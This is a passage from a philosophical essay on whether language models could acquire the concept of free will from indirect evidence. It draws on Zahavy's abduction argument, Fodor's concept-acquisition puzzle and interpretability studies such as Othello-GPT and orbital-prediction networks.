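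### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more specific proposal in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), which starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Suppose a neighbour's van always stalls on steep hills. Deduction applies that rule to a case. If the neighbour is driving up a steep hill, the van will stall. Induction infers the rule from many cases in which the van stalled. Abduction looks for an explanation of something surprising. If the neighbour is six hours late, perhaps he took the hill road.

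Abduction can easily go wrong, since the neighbour may have stopped for a drink, but it can also introduce an idea that wasn't in the evidence. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching a patient's symptoms to a known disease. But he thinks they cannot invent an explanation that nobody has put into words.

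Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He argues that induction could not have produced it, because Newton's theory made almost no errors. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it, which is why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce, and might well have added Vulcan to explain the shift, as astronomers did. The measurements of starlight bending near the Sun that supported Einstein's theory came years after he published it.

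One could object that Einstein was still compressing something, since he replaced separate accounts of inertia and gravity with a single one. Zahavy answers that the theory looks simple only in hindsight. Einstein made physics more complicated before he arrived at it, and nothing would have led a program that searches for the simplest description to do the same.

Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because deduction needs premises and Einstein had to find his. Zahavy concedes that a model could notice that the constant speed of light in the equations of electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's idea of time, much as it might find a bug in a program. Given Einstein's assumptions, a model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even catch the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to abandon an almost correct equation in 1913 and delayed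 the theory by two years.

That leaves the assumptions. Einstein said the happiest thought of his life was that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor meets them all at the same time, whatever they are made of, just as if they were falling. Einstein concluded that no one in the box could tell gravity from acceleration.

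Zahavy calls this "manipulative abduction", or finding a hypothesis by doing something. Einstein manipulated an imagined scene, which he could do because he had felt his own weight. Einstein once said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. A language model has the words for weight but has never felt it, so Zahavy concludes that it can work out what existing ideas imply but can't form new ones. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

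He intends this proposal for the physical sciences and says that other subjects would need other kinds of simulation. For free will, the equivalent of the falling lift might be imagining oneself about to choose, which doesn't obviously require a body.

### Replies to Zahavy

The way Einstein found an idea need not be the only way to find it. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, report a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route. Feynman started from quantum theory and special relativity and treated gravity as the effect of a particle. His derivation shows that the equations can be reached without considering falling bodies. But Feynman already knew the equations, so his derivation is weaker evidence that someone who didn't know them would have taken the same route.

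Balani and Panda also describe a reply by Farmer, who thinks most scientific abduction may need a body but makes an exception for what he calls "identity abduction". This means recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same, perhaps because a diagram shows what they have in common. Einstein's insight about gravity and acceleration may be an example. The exception could matter for free will, because the person who first worried about determinism had to see that an ordinary cause might excuse someone, as being dragged onto a boat would.

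Balani and Panda themselves offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900, classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck avoided this by supposing that matter exchanges energy only in units of *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency of the radiation and *h* is a constant. At high frequencies a single unit is so large that the object's heat can rarely supply one, so the total energy given off stays finite. Planck reached this idea through mathematics, without imagining any bodily sensation.

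Balani and Panda are nonetheless pessimistic about language models. They think a system will give up a basic rule only if keeping it carries a physical penalty, and that a model with fixed weights faces no such penalty for being wrong. As evidence, they say that the spread of a model's output probabilities hardly changed as tasks got harder, even though its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This suggests that the model was bad at detecting its own difficulties, but it doesn't show that the remedy has to be a physical penalty. Planck called his step an act of desperation, but a person can be desperate for a better theory even if keeping the old one takes no extra energy. The argument about fixed weights also doesn't apply during training, when errors change the model.

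Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested part of the dispute by giving fourteen models incomplete mathematical structures to fill in. In the simplest case, the missing part is a set, and the natural way to complete the structure is to put one element in it. The researchers ruled out that answer by requiring the set to have at most three elements and an operation that moves at least one of them, leaves the connections to the rest of the structure unchanged and undoes itself when repeated. Apart from the choice of names, the only answer that works is a set of three elements in which one stays put and the other two swap places.

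Three commercial models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all fourteen models, only one of 13,300 constrained responses was the natural answer. So a model can avoid the obvious way of completing a pattern and construct something that was not in the data.

But Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and they say that Einstein's jump also involved finding those. In Nora's case, it would be like telling the model that Daniel has some property that her neighbour lacks, that this property explains why she shouted at only one of them, and that it has nothing to do with parties. Those hints would give the model most of the solution. Experiments on models trained only on text from before relativity bear more directly on Zahavy's claim.

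His account of this one discovery is still plausible after these replies, but it doesn't prove that a language model must lack what the discovery required. It still matters for free will, because it suggests that even a text containing every ingredient of the concept might not be enough without someone who finds the blame and excuses in it puzzling.

### Someone had to be first

Almost everyone who can explain free will learned about it from other people, such as parents or philosophy lecturers. If learning from others means a model has no real grasp of the concept, then a philosophy student has none either. Turing's remark about the seed planted by teaching already contains this parity objection.

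The obvious reply is that humans as a group once had no concept of free will and then developed one, which no earlier human text could have given them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people and models are alike in every relevant way. It shows that some people, with human bodies and human lives, could develop the concept over several centuries of argument, but not that the average philosophy student could.

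It also isn't much evidence that no model has originated the concept of free will, as Epictetus did. Every widely used model was trained on text about free will, so none has had the chance to come up with it first. Similarly, nobody born today has invented the wheel, but we wouldn't conclude from this that they are incapable of inventing it.

A fairer comparison would also consider how much a person starts with. Epictetus had Stoic teachers, a language full of words for blame and power, and a lifetime of making decisions. A model could have the teachers' writings and the language. The parity objection can't show whether it also has anything that could stand in for the decisions.

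### What a fluent explanation is evidence of

If a model's training text contained explanations of free will, its ability to explain free will fluently is no evidence that it derived the concept. This weaker claim requires none of the disputed premises.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that we think there is a 10% chance that a model could derive the concept of free will by itself. If it has read thousands of explanations of free will, it will explain the concept well 99% of the time whether or not it could have derived it, so hearing a good explanation leaves our estimate at 10%.

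Now suppose its developers removed the concept from all its training data. Say the model would give a good explanation 60% of the time if it could derive the concept, and 2% of the time if it couldn't, because some text had slipped through. A good explanation then multiplies the odds that it can derive the concept by 30, from 1:9 to 30:9, which raises our estimate to about 77%. The explanation is strong evidence here, though the same paragraph about free will would be worthless as evidence if the training data had contained the concept.

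The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors (2025) make a related point about abduction. As Balani and Panda summarise it, a model can produce what looks like a new hypothesis because its training text is full of the results of human reasoning. Even a good hypothesis doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to it.

We can't tell from a model's explanation of free will whether it needed the explanations it had read, even if it also learns from rewards and does far more than rearrange sentences. None of the objections to the numbered argument refutes this weaker claim. The parity objection supports it, because the same is true of people. A student's excellent essay on free will, written after a term of lectures, is no evidence that the student would have thought of the problem alone.

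The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. Millière and Buckner treat the idea that a language model is a Blockhead as a null hypothesis, a dull explanation to keep until the evidence rules it out. For free will, the dull explanation is that the model learned the concept from people who already had it. Better answers about free will can show that a model isn't a Blockhead, for instance if it handles cases nobody has written about. But they can't rule out that it learned the concept from people, since a good student who has read van Inwagen can handle new cases too.

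The weaker claim does not show that models are unable to derive the concept of free will, because a model that had read about it would give the same fluent explanation whether or not it could have derived the concept itself.

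## Whether any learner can gain a concept it could not already express

People who doubt that a language model can acquire an entirely new concept usually assume that humans can. Jerry Fodor denied this. If he was right, a model that could only build concepts from those it already had would be in the same position as a child, and the question would be whether the concept of free will can be built that way. Fodor said his argument wasn't especially original and traced its main step to Locke and Hume.

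### Hume's missing shade of blue

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume distinguished impressions (the sensations and feelings we have at the time) from ideas (the fainter versions we remember or imagine). His copy principle holds that every simple idea copies an earlier impression. A complex idea need not copy an impression, because the mind can build it from simple ideas. Nobody has seen a golden mountain, but anyone who has seen gold and a mountain can imagine one.

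He also used the principle to test philosophers' terms. When a term seemed empty, he asked which impression its idea came from. He tested the idea of power this way by considering what happens when we decide to move an arm. He thought we learn from experience that the arm moves after we decide, but never feel what connects the two.

Hume allowed one exception to his rule that every simple idea comes from an impression. Suppose someone has seen every shade of blue except one, and sees all the others laid out from darkest to lightest. Hume thought this person would notice a gap and could imagine the missing shade, though he considered the case too unusual to matter. The exception is encouraging for a learner that has only patterns, because the idea comes from its place in a pattern. But the person needed to have seen other blues, since someone who had seen only greys would have no such gap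 to fill.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor published his argument in 1975 and restated it at a symposium thirty years later. The transcript, Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, also records the replies. In outline, the argument is:

1. Learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it against evidence.
2. A learner has to state those hypotheses in concepts it already has.
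3. So whatever a learner learns, its existing concepts could already express.

Psychologists often study concept learning by showing people shapes of different sizes and colours and asking them to work out which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. People can consider this hypothesis only if they have the concepts of small, red and "or", however many daxes they see. Evidence can make a learner more confident in one hypothesis than another, but on Fodor's view it can't add a hypothesis that the learner was unable to state.

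Fodor's argument divides concepts into two kinds. A learner can assemble a definable concept from others, as "lift" might be assembled from "cause", "go" and "up". A primitive concept, which has no such definition, must be innate or come from some process other than learning, such as a blow to the head, one of Fodor's examples.

In 1981 Fodor added that hardly any ordinary word has a definition. "Paint", for example, can't just mean "cover with paint", because a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders has not painted them. He concluded that people are born with nearly all their concepts, including the concept of a carburettor, though it may take some experience to trigger them. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, quote his remark that he wasn't convinced himself.

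By the time of the symposium, Fodor thought he could do without the claim about definitions. Suppose "bachelor" means "unmarried man". To learn this, someone has to consider the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men. Fodor said that anyone who can think about unmarried men already has the concept of a bachelor.

That version assumes that anyone who can think about a property has the concept of it. Fodor knew that most psychologists disagreed, because they identified having a concept with skills such as sorting. He thought they had it backwards, since people sort things by thinking about them. But someone who could combine "unmarried" and "man" but never has does not yet sort people into bachelors and others, so if having a concept is an ability, that person still has something to learn.

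Fodor's argument also applies equally to people and machines. If free will can be defined using simpler concepts, a model that has those concepts could in principle assemble it. If it is primitive, then people, including Epictetus, didn't learn it either.

### How children learn to count

In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2011) replies that a learner can have a word before having the concept it will express. Her main example is counting. Babies can keep track of three or four objects at once, and they can judge roughly how many things are in a larger group, though not precisely enough to tell ten from eleven. Neither ability lets them represent exactly seven.

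Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children learn to recite the number words in order. At first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They then work out that "one" applies to a single thing, but treat every other number word as meaning something like "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and after that "three" and "four". Then they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the group, so they can work out what "seven" means without a separate lesson. They reach this point a year and a half to two years after learning the list.

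Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The number words begin as placeholders, whose only meaning comes from their relations to one another, in this case their order. The child then draws an analogy between that order and a series of groups in which each group has one more item than the last.

Scientists do something similar. The astronomer Johannes Kepler thought the Sun somehow drove the planets around, and he coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever did it. Analogies with light and magnetism helped him fill in the details, and the idea became a precursor of Newton's gravity. Kepler had to invent his placeholder, while children get theirs from adults. A model whose training text contained the phrase "free will" but no explanation of it would be in the child's position. If the phrase were missing too, the model would have to invent a placeholder,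 as Kepler did.

Fodor's defenders reply that children couldn't have drawn the analogy unless they could already represent its result. In *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2011) also doubts that children learn the whole numbers in the way Carey describes. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) started from this dispute and tested whether a language model could discover zero.

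The same disagreement came up at the symposium over the word "brother". The psychologist Dedre Gentner said that young children call a boy "brother" without knowing that having a sibling is what makes him one. When they hear somebody else called a brother, they wonder why. Fodor answered that children could never start learning this way unless they already had the concept to interpret the evidence with. Gentner conceded that children must begin with some primitives, but said she didn't know what they were.

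### What a learner could express and what it has expressed

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning can't extend the range of what a human mind could express, but they think people can still learn concepts. They argue that people, like general-purpose computers, could carry out any possible computation if they had unlimited time and memory. If concepts are computations, every concept was within that range from the start. Learning changes how easily a person can reach a particular concept.

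They illustrate this with word processors. An ordinary one can display the text of *The Hobbit*, but only if someone types it in, which takes about 587,000 bits of information. Another has nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which adds one chapter. There are 19! possible orders, or about 10¹⁷, so the user has to supply only log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. Both machines could display the book, but it would be strange to say that both contain it equally. Rule and Piantadosi therefore propose that

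degree of possession = *T* − *R*

where *T* is the information needed to specify a concept and *R* is the information the learner must still get from outside. For the machine with chapter buttons, this is 587,000 − 57, or nearly everything. For the ordinary word processor, it is close to zero.

Existing concepts can even make a new one harder to learn. People who are used to Newton's ideas of space and time may need more information to grasp relativity than it would take to specify the theory. Similarly, a model whose training text described people exactly as it described the weather might have to unlearn a good deal before it could treat a person's actions as open.

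A learner with limited memory can also gain concepts by naming groups of symbols. Suppose a mind can combine only five symbols at once, so it can't have a thought that needs six. If it gives one name to three of those symbols and another name to the other three, it can have the thought by combining the two names. "Free will" is a name of this kind. It lets us ask whether a drug took away someone's free will without going through a definition first.

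A follower of Fodor could complain that this changes the subject, because Fodor was asking about the total range. Carey replies, in a passage Rule and Piantadosi quote, that in Fodor's sense everyone possesses at birth every concept they will ever have, which makes possession "unproblematic, but empty". I think Carey is right about what psychologists want to explain. Her reply also gives us a better question about free will, which is how much a model would still need to be told. Nobody has calculated *T* or *R* for free will.

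### Defining several terms at once

The philosopher David Lewis, building on work by Frank Ramsey, showed how to define several new terms together by the roles they play. He imagined a detective explaining that X, Y and Z plotted to kill a man, that X had once been the victim's business partner, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they understand that three people did these things. If exactly one trio fits the story, the listeners have learned who X is.

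The method works the same way for a theory. Write the theory as *T*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), where the *t*s are the new terms and everything else is in words the reader already knows. Then replace the new terms with variables:

∃*x*₁ … ∃*x*ₙ *T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

This is the claim that some things are related in the way the theory describes. Each new term names the thing that fills its place in that description, provided that only one set of things fits. The new terms no longer appear in the description, so the definition isn't circular.

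Suppose a model has read thousands of stories like those about Nora's van, in which she shouts at Daniel for staying at a party and gives soup to the neighbour who broke down. It could summarise them like this:

> There is a feature X of actions and a kind of fact Y. People shout at someone whose action did harm if the action had X, and they stop when they learn a fact of kind Y. An action does not have X if a fact of kind Y applies to it.

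X is roughly being up to the person, and Y is an excuse. A learner could define both without having a word for either. *The origins of concepts*, by the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf (2008), argues that people can also create new primitive concepts, and that doing so counts as learning. Rule and Piantadosi describe his example of someone who goes from "the thing I had for lunch" to "sandwich", and can then think about sandwiches that have nothing to do with lunch. A model that gave X its own label could similarly judge whether a gambler's losses had X, without reference to vans.

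The argument is weakest in requiring that only one pair fits. X might instead be "the kind of action that shouting discourages". Shouting at Daniel may get him home earlier next time, but shouting at someone whose van has broken down won't fix the van. More stories might not distinguish these two readings, and some philosophers think responsibility really is a matter of what blame can change.

Fodor had a more general objection to defining concepts by their place in a theory. He said that concepts come before theories, as words come before sentences, because we need concepts to state a theory. He also argued that roles don't combine properly, since the roles of "brown" and "cow" don't add up to the role of "brown cow". The philosopher Stephen Laurence replied at the symposium that a role only has to fix what a concept refers to, and the references can then combine. Fodor asked how a role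 could fix what a concept refers to.

Lewis's method doesn't refute Fodor, since a learner still needs the old words and enough logic to say "there is a feature such that". But it shows that some concepts that can't be defined alone can be defined together with related ones. Carey thinks that children and scientists often acquire concepts in such groups. Students learn mass and force together, for example, because each helps to explain the other.

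### Building "could have done otherwise"

We can now try to build part of free will from four of its simpler ingredients: action, situation, ability and "if".

> A person who did one thing could have done otherwise if there was another action that they were able to do, that nothing in the situation prevented, and that they would have done if they had set about it.

For Daniel, the other action is driving home by six. He can drive, the door was open and the van worked, so if he had set about driving home, he would have arrived. The neighbour can drive too, but if he had set about it, he would still have been stuck on the hill. The definition separates the two men without mentioning blame, choice or the will. It also excludes the bridge that could have collapsed, because a bridge doesn't set about anything.

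The definition handles some other cases badly. The philosopher J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He set about holing it and failed. We can repair the definition by saying that the person would *probably* have succeeded.

An example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer is a stronger objection to the definition. Someone is offered a bowl of red sweets but has a pathological horror of them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he had reached for one, he would have got it, so the definition implies that he could have taken one. But he couldn't bring himself to reach. The obvious repair is to require that he could have reached for one, but that puts "could have" back into the definition, and defining it again in the same way only repeats the problem. Counting the horror as a lack of ability doesn't help much either,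 because we would then need to know which states of mind take away an ability and which, like Daniel's enjoyment of the party, merely make someone unwilling.

The definition also doesn't rule out determinism. It depends on what would have happened if Daniel had set off, which may have a clear answer even if the past and the laws of nature guaranteed that he wouldn't. Alexander of Aphrodisias would not have accepted this. We could add his condition without using any mysterious words, by saying that "everything up to that moment was the same, and he might still have left." But a radioactive atom might meet the same condition, since nothing earlier settles when it decays. If Daniel's leaving were like that, it would be a matter of luck, and it is hard to see why Nora should blame him for not leaving.

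### Whether free will is a primitive notion

Compatibilists don't need Alexander's condition. Hume, for example, defined liberty as the power to act or not to act, depending on what we decide, and thought everyone who isn't a prisoner in chains has it. Later compatibilists have added requirements to deal with cases like the red sweets, such as that a person can respond to reasons. They disagree about the details, but they use ordinary concepts, so on their accounts free will looks definable. A model could acquire the concept by combining what people say about wanting, deciding and being prevented.

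Agent causation is another way to explain what Daniel has and the atom lacks. Its defenders, including Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Roderick Chisholm in the twentieth, held that people themselves cause their decisions, and that this isn't shorthand for their desires or brain events causing them. If this relation between a person and a decision can't be explained in simpler terms, the concept of it may be primitive. On Fodor's division, nobody could then learn it.

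Reid thought we get the idea of active power from our own voluntary efforts. If he was right, a learner with only text would lack the experience that gives us the idea. Hume, however, looked for an experience of power in voluntary effort and couldn't find one.

Research on babies suggests that some of the notion might be less basic than it seems. The psychologist Jean Mandler told the symposium that a baby's first concept of an animal need only be of a thing that starts moving without being touched, responds to other things from a distance, and moves rhythmically. A text could easily convey all three features. But "nothing touched it" is a weaker idea than "it moved itself", and Carey denies that a learner could build the concept of an agent from paths and shapes. She thinks babies are born able to represent agents and their goals, though her evidence comes from babies of at least five months.

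Even if agent causation is primitive, a learner may identify it by its role. Agent causation is supposed to start with the person, not be settled by earlier events, and make blame fair. Many philosophers think nothing plays this role, and they must understand the idea well enough to reject it. A model that worked out the role could sort cases and draw inferences as they do. Reid might say the model still lacked the idea itself, but it would have everything it needed to take part in the debate about agent causation.

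### A learner without a list of concepts

Fodor's argument is easiest to follow for a learner that has a list of basic concepts and rules for combining them. A neural network has no such list, only weights, which usually start out random. At the symposium, Timothy Rogers presented a small network he had built with James McClelland. They trained it on facts about eight plants and animals, such as that a canary can sing. At first it treated all eight alike. Although nobody had given it the category "bird", during training it separated the animals from the plants, then the birds from the fish and the trees from the flowers, and finally one bird from another.

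Rogers and McClelland then added three more sets of eight items. No set shared any features with another, but the similarities within each set followed the same pattern. The network came to represent items with the same place in different sets as alike, though imperfectly. A model would need to detect this kind of similarity between a man who stays at a party and a nurse who skips a safety check. The result is still a long way from learning the concept of free will, because they had built the shared pattern into the training examples. Earlier that day, Fodor had objected to McClelland that statistical clusters don't combine as concepts do.

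A version of Fodor's argument still applies because, as Rule and Piantadosi point out, a network's design fixes which settings of its weights are possible, and training only selects among them. But those settings are not built from concepts. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of a letter stored on a computer, which consists of bits, not smaller letters. Training could likewise build a concept from simpler parts even if that concept cannot be defined in terms of other concepts. *Are most of our concepts innate?* (1993) defends a similar view, that a concept can be primitive at one level of explanation and still be at least partly acquired.

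Current models can explain free will and apply it to new cases. If that counts as having the concept, then some setting of their weights expresses it. A network of the same design, trained on text that never states the concept, could have the same setting, so Fodor's argument can't show that the network is unable to acquire it. It remains uncertain whether such text contains enough information for training to produce that setting.

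## How a model learns things its text never states

Text that never mentions free will could teach a model the concept only if the model can learn enough from indirect evidence, meaning text that follows a pattern without stating it. Models certainly learn some things this way, because knowing an unstated fact can make many passages easier to predict.

### Why training favours a hidden fact

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 stories like Nora's two, about different people and without any talk of choice or blame. Half end with someone shouting, as Nora does at Daniel, and half end with someone giving soup to a neighbour, as she does in her other story. A model that ignores the reason for the delay can do no better than give each ending a probability of 50%. Its penalty is then −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, per story.

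Now suppose a model tracks whether something stopped the borrower from coming back. No story says that this matters, but details such as a stalled engine make it possible to work out. If the model gives 95% to the ending that this fact suggests, and is right 95% of the time, its average penalty is

−(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

Training therefore pushes the model towards representing the hidden fact, even though nobody has labelled it.

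Training may push the model only weakly towards the concept if a simpler rule works nearly as well. For example, a model could learn a list in which parties, films and drink lead to shouting, while breakdowns, illness and robbery lead to soup, and this list might cover 80% of the stories.

| What the model uses | Penalty if the cause is on the list | Penalty if it isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
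| Nothing about the cause | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The list | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Whether something stopped the borrower | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The list accounts for four fifths of the improvement without any general idea of being stopped. The general idea adds only another 0.10 per story, all of it from unusual cases, such as a borrower trapped in a boathouse by a swan. More text would lengthen the list and shrink this advantage. But a network has a limited number of weights, and one general feature may take up less room than thousands of separate entries. These figures are invented, so we can't use them to judge which effect is stronger. Researchers have studied the question in simpler settings, where they know what the hidden fact is.

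### Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves gives only the square where each disc went, but a player also needs to know the discs' current colours to work out which moves are legal next.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on these lists without telling it the rules or that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

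They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe may have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the network.

Another experiment largely answers this worry. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed a change to one square. The network's predicted moves then fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. So the network was using something like a board to predict moves.

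*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found that simpler probes could also read the board. Li and colleagues had looked for black and white discs, but the network represented each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reported that simple probes using those categories were more than 99% accurate. Anyone looking for free will inside a model could have the same difficulty, because the experimenter chooses which distinction to probe for, and the model may use a slightly different one.

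The finding holds for other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, and with enough random games all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to about 3% to 6%. Yuan and Søgaard present the results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim that text alone can't teach meaning. The results do show that a system can learn about something its data describe only indirectly, though Bender and Koller could reply that a board position isn't a communicative intent.

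It is less clear that the network learned the rules in a general form. Singh and colleagues found that short rules described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer well. Some units, for example, responded when a move became legal along a particular diagonal. A human player would apply one rule about trapping discs to the whole board, while the network seems to rely partly on many narrow rules, which is closer to the list of excuses than to the general idea of being stopped.

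Networks trained on championship games did worse. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier study in which such a network accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. This is probably because experts play a narrow range of moves, so a network can predict them well from familiar sequences. Human writing about blame may be more like championship play, since it keeps returning to the same few excuses.

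### Predicting orbits without one law of gravity

Free will is supposed to apply to every choice anyone makes, so it is more like a law of nature than a board position, which is a fact about one game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions would learn Newton's law of gravity. The network had 109 million weights and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

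Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. This law had generated all the training data, but the data contained only positions. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, to predict the force. If the network had been using Newton's law, this should have been easy.

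The network predicted the forces badly. The researchers fitted an equation to its predictions for five different samples of solar systems and got five different equations, all wrong. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. The strange equations may partly result from fitting a formula to poor predictions, so it would be a mistake to treat them as theories the network had learned. But the network clearly wasn't applying one law to all the solar systems.

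Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on a few examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The network already trained on Othello scored 0.703 for this consistency, where 1 is perfect, about the same as an untrained network (0.708). When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. Training had led the network to rely on the board only as far as predicting the next move required. This is compatible with the probe results, since a network can contain information that it doesn't use when it learns a new task.

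Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the orbital experiment was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. The network never learned an accurate map of space, which it needed to calculate distances. Liu and colleagues gave their own network positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so it would learn to recover from small errors.

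The improved network still did not learn Newton's law when it received 100 earlier positions as input. Probes showed that it represented the shape of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) but the forces less well (about 0.9). It was using the approach of Kepler, who described the orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When the network received only the last two positions, it represented the forces better than the ellipses, and almost perfectly (about 0.999).

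The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because its method was less sensitive to noise. Lower prediction error therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's explanation. This supports part of Zahavy's argument, that reducing errors alone may not lead a program to a deeper theory. But the same kind of network can represent Newton's forces if a designer removes the easier method. For free will, a designer might do this by writing stories with so many unusual causes that a model could not rely on a list of excuses.

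Liu and colleagues point out that their network never output an equation, and that they found the forces only because they knew what to look for. Someone who didn't know Newtonian mechanics might have missed them.

### Grammar with the examples removed

The Othello and orbital networks had no sentences to learn from. Studies of grammar are closer to the free will case because they remove something from real text and test whether a model still learns it. Abhinav Patil and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as Filtered Corpus Training. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) summarises their result: they withheld the direct evidence for particular grammatical constructions, and the models learned the constructions anyway. Other research found that small models could learn the grammar of phrases like "a beautiful five days" without seeing any such phrases, apparently by learning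 from related ones.

These results concern which sentences are acceptable, not what they mean. Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, tested form and meaning separately. They trained small models on about 100 million words of text, roughly as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. The text contained the expression "let alone" fewer than 300 times.

The tests of form checked whether the models had learned restrictions that apply to "let alone" but not to "and". People say "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate", but not "I could lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate". The models scored between 88% and 99% on three such tests, where guessing would score 25%.

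To test meaning, the researchers followed the correct sentence with either "The red crate is heavier than the blue crate" or the reverse. Anyone who understands "let alone" knows that the red crate is heavier. A model had to get the answer right with the colours in both orders, so one that just preferred a particular follow-up would fail. The models scored 4.9%, well below chance. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 scored 94% on a version of the test that put the questions in a prompt.

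Scivetti and colleagues then removed "let alone" and three similar expressions, such as "much less", and retrained the models. The scores for form stayed above 90%, and were still 85% to 92% when the researchers also removed simple comparisons containing "more than" or "less than". But removing every sentence with the word "let" cut two of the three scores to below 6%, so the models needed to see the word in other uses. The score for meaning never rose above about 11%.

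A test score can easily overstate what a model has learned. On the test of whether "let alone" needs a negative such as "couldn't", models whose training text contained neither "let" nor "alone" still scored 63%. They couldn't have learned anything about the expression, so they must have used some other clue.

A model trained on filtered text about people could show the same split for free will. It might learn that "could have" sounds natural in a complaint about Daniel and odd in one about the neighbour, which would be knowledge of form. It would also need to infer from Nora's anger that Daniel was able to leave, and to drop that inference on learning that somebody had locked the door. A test that only measured how naturally the model completes sentences could miss this difference.

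GPT-4.1's score shows that a language model can learn the meaning of "let alone", but GPT-4.1's training text would have contained many examples of the expression, so the score doesn't show that a model can learn it from indirect evidence. Testing that would require training a model of the same size on text without the expression.

A model may not keep what it learns from indirect evidence. Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it would continue phrases like "Sue cried because" with "she". Early in training it was correct in 94% of test cases. Later its score fell almost to zero, although the supporting examples were still in the text. A general tendency to write "he", the more common pronoun, had displaced the rule that "she" follows a female name. A model trained on children's stories, which contained more frequent support for the rule,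 kept it.

This complicates filtering free will out of the training text, because removing the arguments about it also removes many ordinary examples of people choosing and being stopped. A model might then fail because the remaining examples were too rare, not because it couldn't learn from them. Larger models may have less trouble, since public models with 410 million weights or more did not show the same decline.

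### Naming City 50337

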